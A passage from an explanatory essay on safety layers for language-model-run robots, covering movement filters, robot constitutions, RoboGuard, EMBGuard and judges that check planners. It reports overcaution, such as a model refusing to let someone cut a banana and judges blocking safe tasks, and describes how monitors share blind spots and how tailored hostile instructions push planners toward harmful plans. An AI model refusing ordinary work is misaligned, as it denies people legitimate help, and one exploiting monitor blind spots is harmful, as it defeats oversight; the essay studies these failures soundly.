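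The supervisor had a clearer advantage when the rules changed. Neufeld added permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. In the large game, the supervised agent ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. The agent trained with the penalty ate only 18 blue ghosts, because its inputs counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. After Neufeld gave it separate inputs for the two colours, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. An engineer could easily overlook a missing input like this in a robot that has thousands of inputs.

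### Training and filtering robots that follow instructions

Designers face the same choice on a larger scale with robots that use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They can train the model to avoid harm, or leave it unchanged and filter its movements while the robot works. Training by trial and error is harder for a robot than for a chatbot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that rewards from physical trials are expensive to collect and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences.

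SafeVLA, a prominent example of the training approach, uses reinforcement learning with explicit safety constraints, so the model learns to do its task while keeping a measured safety cost low. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes a run-time layer instead, objects that such training makes safety a soft objective and leaves nothing to enforce a boundary when the robot moves. The objection is fair with respect to guarantees, because a robot can satisfy a constraint on average cost over many runs and still hit someone in one of them. But a filter also fails if it has the wrong information, so a trained robot without a guarantee won't necessarily have more collisions than a filtered one.

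Better training can reduce the remaining harm. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that, across five benchmarks in navigation and object handling, its method lowered cumulative safety cost by 57 per cent on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 13 percentage points. Despite its name, ShieldVLA changes how the model learns. It trains a second network to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid danger, much as the corridor shield computed which states were lost. Training rewards progress on the task while the robot can still avoid danger, and concentrates on recovery when danger is near. Another AI model assigns the safety scores using a written rubric, so people don't have to label the images, but a hazard that this model overlooks may never enter the training.

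*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes KNOWS, a filter that works alongside an unchanged model. The paper reports collision rates up to 43 per cent lower than with earlier filters, and less computing overhead. The 43 per cent can't be compared with ShieldVLA's 57 per cent, because it is a best case for collisions relative to other filters, while ShieldVLA's figure is an average for safety cost relative to another trained model.

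*SafeDojo* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It trains a vision-language-action model under a safety constraint, using a learned video simulator to predict collisions, and compares the result with a run-time filter and with other training methods. This tests both designs on the same tasks, although the developers of one of the methods ran the comparison. A fuller test would also include the trained model with the filter on, since the combination did best in the small Pac-Man game.

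### What a movement filter has to measure

Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast a robot may approach a hazard. Write h for the robot's distance from an obstacle minus a safety margin, u₀ for the movement that the model proposes and u for the movement that the robot makes. A common form of the filter chooses the u that

minimises |u − u₀|² + c·ξ², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − ξ.

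Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α(h) is the fastest rate at which h may fall, which shrinks to zero as h does. The filter changes the proposed movement as little as it can to satisfy this limit. When no movement satisfies it, the slack ξ ≥ 0 lets the filter relax the limit, and c sets the penalty for doing so.

Suppose the margin is 5 centimetres and α(h) is 2h per second. When a gripper is 15 centimetres from a glass bottle, h is 10 centimetres, so the gripper may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second. At 6 centimetres the limit is 2 centimetres per second, and at 5 centimetres the gripper may not move any closer. If the camera overestimates every distance by 5 centimetres, the gripper can touch the bottle while the filter calculates that the full margin remains.

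Vision-language-action models often propose a sequence of movements at once. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) argues that checking each movement separately suits these models poorly, and filters the whole sequence together. In a real-world demonstration, a robot arm using this filter went around a fragile bottle and completed its task.

The filter also has to distinguish obstacles from objects the robot is supposed to touch. If it treated a cup as an obstacle, the robot could never pick it up. *Your Model Already Knows* uses the vision-language-action model's own attention to identify the target object, and treats other objects as obstacles. A tracker updates their positions as they move. Engineers don't have to label every object by hand, but the filter is less independent of the model. If the model misinterprets an instruction and attends to the wrong object, the filter may stop treating that object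 as an obstacle when the robot reaches for it.

Other researchers are trying to reduce how much a filter has to measure. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) starts with a filter that has privileged information about the surroundings and trains a second one to imitate it from ordinary camera images. In use, the second filter doesn't need to calculate the positions of the robot or the obstacles. In simulation and with a real robot, it increased the share of runs without collisions and kept the robot further from a person. But it is itself a trained network, so engineers can no longer check its rule by reading a distance and a margin. Its developers have not yet produced a single filter that works in unfamiliar places.

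Distance is also a poor measure of some hazards. A robot could keep every required distance while pouring bleach into a drinking glass, because the danger comes from what the liquid is and who might drink it. A filter could block that action only if its designers had given it a way to recognise bleach and a rule about where bleach may go.

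## Safety rules for robots run by language models

In many newer robots, a language model writes the plan. If such a robot pours bleach into a drinking glass, the mistake is in that plan. Designers give the model a list of commands the robot can carry out, such as "go to the kitchen" and "pick up the jug", together with a map or camera images. The model turns a person's instruction into a sequence of these commands. Other software converts each command into movement, and the model revises the plan if a step fails.

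*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a current system of this kind. One model observes the room, talks to people and plans tasks that last several minutes, while a vision-language-action model moves the robot. The planner is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026), so it probably shares a general-purpose model's broad knowledge and some of its gaps.

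### Safe movements and a dangerous plan

Suppose someone tells a household robot to water a plant on a windowsill directly above a power strip. The robot can lift the watering can gently, keep its distance from people and furniture, and pour without touching the pot. Every movement is physically safe, but water may run onto the power strip. *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the risk comes from the combination of an action and a scene. It would be absurd to ban the robot from watering plants or approaching power strips, because it could make the room safer by moving the strip first.

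In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use "semantic safety" to mean the common-sense limits that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

Most language models could explain why water and electricity are dangerous together, but a planner built on one doesn't always use such knowledge. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* reports that the most cautious of eight planning systems refused only 10 per cent of explicitly hazardous tasks on one benchmark. On another, many systems detected hazards but failed to plan around them. Newer planners may do better.

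### Robot constitutions

Roboticists used to dismiss Asimov's laws partly because nobody could program a robot in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wrote safety rules in ordinary sentences and put them in the instructions of a model that judges whether an action breaks them. They call such a set of rules a constitution. People wrote some of their constitutions, and models generated others as follows:

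1. A model looks at a photograph of an ordinary home or office and proposes a dangerous change, such as a chainsaw on the table. An image generator makes the change.
2. The model invents good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, and writes rules to prevent the bad ones. One result was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
3. A program merges the rules, adding a new one only if the existing rules don't already cover it or conflict with it ethically.
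4. A model looks for a case in which a rule gives the wrong answer, amends the rule and repeats the search. A robot that follows Asimov's first law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law tells it to minimise harm.

To test the constitutions, the group built the ASIMOV benchmark, which has no connection with DARPA's programme of the same name. Its questions come from the altered photographs, American hospital records of injuries, and ethical dilemmas, many from science fiction. The score is the share of instructions on which the model agrees with people about whether the instruction is undesirable. These are some of the scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro in ordinary operation:

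| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% |
| Asimov's three laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% |
| "Do no harm" | 10 | 86.3% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 297,982 | 87.7% |
| "Good Person", written by a person and amended once | 929 | 88.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average score for the 128 generated rules across two tests. They scored 87.7 per cent in one and lower in the other, which simulated a compromised model. Long and specific constitutions helped much more in that second test.

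In ordinary operation, a three-word constitution did almost as well as one the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues accept that a high score for a short constitution may reflect the underlying model more than the rules. The gain over having no constitution is also hard to interpret, because without one the model had to answer a different, vaguer question. Amending Asimov's laws made them less accurate in this test.

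The Andersons' program learned a principle for their reminder robot that fit in one readable sentence. A care home manager could also read 128 rules of this kind, but checking almost 300,000 characters for mistakes would take days. One generated rule, for example, mistakenly tells the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile objects. A refusal like that is harmless, but a model that counts a banana as fragile may also fail to apply the rule to something it was meant to protect.

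Sermanet and colleagues propose a physically separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body. They tested the checking step but did not build the whole system.

### Turning general rules into a formula for one room

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a layer in which the language model only interprets the rules and conventional software enforces them. RoboGuard's designers supplied three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

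Suppose a robot's map shows a hall, a storeroom and a corridor with exposed wiring. A language model, GPT-4o, works through the rules one at a time and writes a temporal-logic condition for each. The rule about hazardous areas becomes "never go to the corridor". The software joins the conditions into one formula,

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃,

and checks the plan against it step by step. A plan to go through the hall to the storeroom passes. If the plan includes the corridor, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies the formula. The model writes new conditions when the map changes, so if the robot discovers a person in the storeroom, RoboGuard can add a rule to protect them.

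Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formula. Like the proof about uncrewed aircraft, this one covers only what the software represents, so it would hold even if GPT-4o overlooked the exposed wiring.

The baseline was the same GPT-4o planner without RoboGuard. The researchers used 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, in three types of simulated environment. When they made the requests plainly, the planner produced a harmful plan 1.3 per cent of the time without RoboGuard and 0.2 per cent with it. Under hostile instructions, RoboGuard reduced the share of harmful plans that went ahead from as much as 92.3 per cent to 2.3 per cent, and the share stayed at or below about 5 per cent even when the instructions were tailored to defeat RoboGuard. The robot completed all the safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, but there were only ten,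 all simple jobs such as finding objects.

Ravichandran and colleagues also tested a physical robot, a wheeled Jackal. With RoboGuard, the robot carried out none of 35 harmful requests in the hardest condition, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8 per cent.

The failures in simulation came from missing or incorrect conditions, so RoboGuard depends on how well GPT-4o interprets three short sentences. In some cases, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the conditions, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent, although the enforcement software was unchanged.

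### A judge trained on household hazards

EMBGuard is a newer layer that uses no formula. It takes an image of the scene and a proposed action, classifies the action as risky or not, labels the type of risk and describes the hazard. Choi and colleagues call it the first guardrail designed specifically for robots and similar agents, though RoboGuard appeared more than a year earlier.

The judge's training data contains 15,100 pairs of images and actions, covering seven kinds of risk, from fire to contamination. The pairs include variations on the same scene, such as a robot watering a plant above a power strip, moving the strip instead, or watering the plant when no strip is there. Some scenes contain several hazards, only one of which matters for the proposed action. A judge that flags every scene with a power strip would do badly on these examples, so the training discourages needless refusals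 as well as missed dangers.

On a separate set of 329 real scenes, none of the open models tested without this training averaged above 50 per cent on the yes-or-no question of whether there was a risk, which is about what guessing would score. The largest of these models, with 235 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), identified the specific hazard only 27 per cent of the time. Choi and colleagues report that EMBGuard, with 2 or 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised significantly fewer false alarms. Its small size also makes it easier to run on a robot. But engineers can prove that RoboGuard follows its own interpretation of a rule, and they can't prove even that much about EMBGuard, because its verdict comes straight from a neural network.

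### A governor that reads only the task description

In March 2026, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, proposed a layer for robot arms that joins a learned risk estimate to a symbolic rule. The learned part is DistilBERT, a small language model. They trained it on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It reads a description of the arm's task and estimates p, the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates

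R = 0.6·p + 0.2·(1 − m) + 0.2·v,

where m is the larger of the two probabilities, safe and unsafe, and v is their variance. If R is below a threshold, the arm performs the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

R depends only on p, the model's probability that a task is unsafe, because the only other probability is 1 − p. The formula's second term adds risk when the model is uncertain, while the third adds risk when it is certain, because the variance is largest then. R still always rises with p, so any threshold for R is equivalent to a threshold for p. A threshold of 0.4, for instance, blocks exactly those tasks to which the model assigns at least a 50 per cent probability of being unsafe. The symbolic part amounts to this one comparison, and the published algorithm has no prohibitions or obligations like those in Arkin's governor.

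The model classified about 73 per cent of 2,782 descriptions correctly. It labelled 324 acceptable descriptions as unacceptable and 419 unacceptable ones as acceptable, so it missed about a third of the unacceptable descriptions. Its validation loss, a measure of error on examples outside the training set, roughly tripled as training continued. The researchers recognise this as overfitting, which means the model was memorising its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones.

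Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut tested the governor on simulated descriptions of robot-arm tasks, not on a physical robot. They call it real-time but don't report the delay or the threshold. The governor also couldn't detect the hazard in watering the plant on the windowsill, because the instruction "water the plant" is the same whether or not there is a power strip below. They say it assesses the intention behind a task and leaves hazards in the surroundings to other safety systems.

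### Adding up small deviations

All of these layers judge an action or a plan when the robot proposes it. A robot that comes slightly too close to an elderly resident once may do no harm, but if it does so all day, the resident may eventually trip over it. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking such deviations over a robot's whole trajectory, the sequence of its states and actions.

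In their scheme, each rule i has a score φᵢ, which is negative when the robot breaks the rule. The deviation at time t is

D_t = Σ αᵢ·max(0, −φᵢ),

where αᵢ is the importance of the rule. A filter similar to those for vision-language-action models chooses the movement u that minimises |u − u₀|² + η·D, where u₀ is again the proposed movement and η is the price of deviation. The new part is a running total called mechanical guilt,

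G = Σ γᵗ·D_t,

where γ is a number no larger than 1. Arkin's guilt score counted only damage beyond what the drone had forecast, but this total counts every deviation. The discount γ has an odd effect on a record of past behaviour. If γ is 0.99, a deviation after 300 steps counts only about 5 per cent as much as the same deviation at the start, so the total could hide the fact that a robot is getting worse.

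The evidence consists of small simulations and short proofs that follow closely from the definitions. One proof shows that a higher penalty on deviation never increases the expected total deviation under the best policy for that penalty. In the main simulation, four agents crossed a shared space on the way to their own goals. Without a filter, near-collisions occurred in 18.7 per cent of time steps. A filter that knew only each agent's own rules reduced this to 17.9 per cent, and one that also knew how far apart the agents should stay reduced it to 3.1 per cent. The full version reduced it to 2.4 per cent, and task completion fell from 96.4 to 91.5 per cent.

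These results show that a filter can enforce a distance rule once somebody supplies it, but not that tracking whole trajectories helps, because the experiment did not compare the filter with an ordinary shield that applied the same rule one step at a time. Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their method with leading alternatives or tested it on physical robots. They also assume that designers can write the rule scores in advance, and suggest that language models might judge compliance in future versions.

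### When a second learned judge helps

If a learned model interprets the rules or estimates the risk, the layer can make the same mistake it was added to catch. A planner that doesn't notice the power strip needs a judge that does. What matters is how often the judge misses the dangerous plans that this planner actually produces:

P(harmful plan goes ahead) = P(planner proposes one) × P(judge misses it, given that the planner proposed it).

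As an invented example, suppose that a planner writes 1,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous, and that on a benchmark the judge misses 20 per cent of dangerous plans and blocks 10 per cent of safe ones.

| How the judge's errors relate to the planner's | Share of the planner's dangerous plans missed | Dangerous plans carried out | Safe plans blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20 | 90 |
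| Partly shared | 60% | 60 | 90 |
| Identical blind spots | 100% | 100 | 90 |

The judge could have the same benchmark score in every row, because a benchmark contains hazards that researchers chose rather than the ones this planner overlooks. If the judge's errors are independent of the planner's, the judge stops 80 dangerous plans and blocks 90 tasks. If their errors partly overlap, it stops 40 dangerous plans and still blocks 90 tasks, which may be worthwhile if the dangers are fires and the blocked tasks are watering plants. If their blind spots are identical, it blocks tasks without stopping any dangerous plans.

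A judge can be partly independent even if it uses the same model as the planner. RoboGuard's judge never receives the user's instructions, so wording that misleads the planner can't directly mislead the judge. This separation helps less with innocent mistakes, because both copies of GPT-4o rely on the same map, and neither can account for a power strip that isn't on it. A separate check may also help when the planner can identify a hazard but misses it while planning the task, as many systems in the benchmarks seemed to do. It won't help much if the model can't identify the combination as dangerous.

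Using a model from another company doesn't guarantee independence either. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a new version of the ASIMOV benchmark. The best models recognised the likely injury in written scenarios more than 90 per cent of the time, but judged the effect of an action correctly no more than 74 per cent of the time. When asked to point to objects in an image while respecting a robot's physical limits, even the best model broke those limits 38.6 per cent of the time. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp and could not lift anything that would swing round in its grip. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to hold the object. The error rates are dated, but companies still train their models on similar material.

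EMBGuard is trained separately from the planner, which should make its errors more independent of the planner's. But GPT-5.1 generated many of its training scenarios, a Google model drew the images, and GPT-5.1 checked them. A hazard that neither model generated could be missing from the training data. The human-made test scenes help check for such gaps, but they don't measure how often EMBGuard catches a particular planner's mistakes.

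RoboGuard's results come closer to measuring how often the planner and the judge fail together, because the judge examined the planner's own output. But with plain requests, the planner produced a harmful plan only about three times in 210 attempts, far too few to estimate that rate. A better test would collect several hundred dangerous plans that a planner wrote by mistake in ordinary homes and count how many the judge misses.

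In Gemini Robotics 2, the planning model is also part of the safety system. According to Parada, it can detect when someone comes too close and stop the robot, and a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether it refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when unsure. This could work well when the planner notices the danger, but when it doesn't, something else has to stop the robot. Parada says that Google DeepMind also uses traditional physical safety measures. Simple devices help because they fail for different reasons than a language model does. A residual-current device, the safety switch in many household fuse boxes, cuts the power when current leaks to earth, even if both the planner and the judge missed the power strip.
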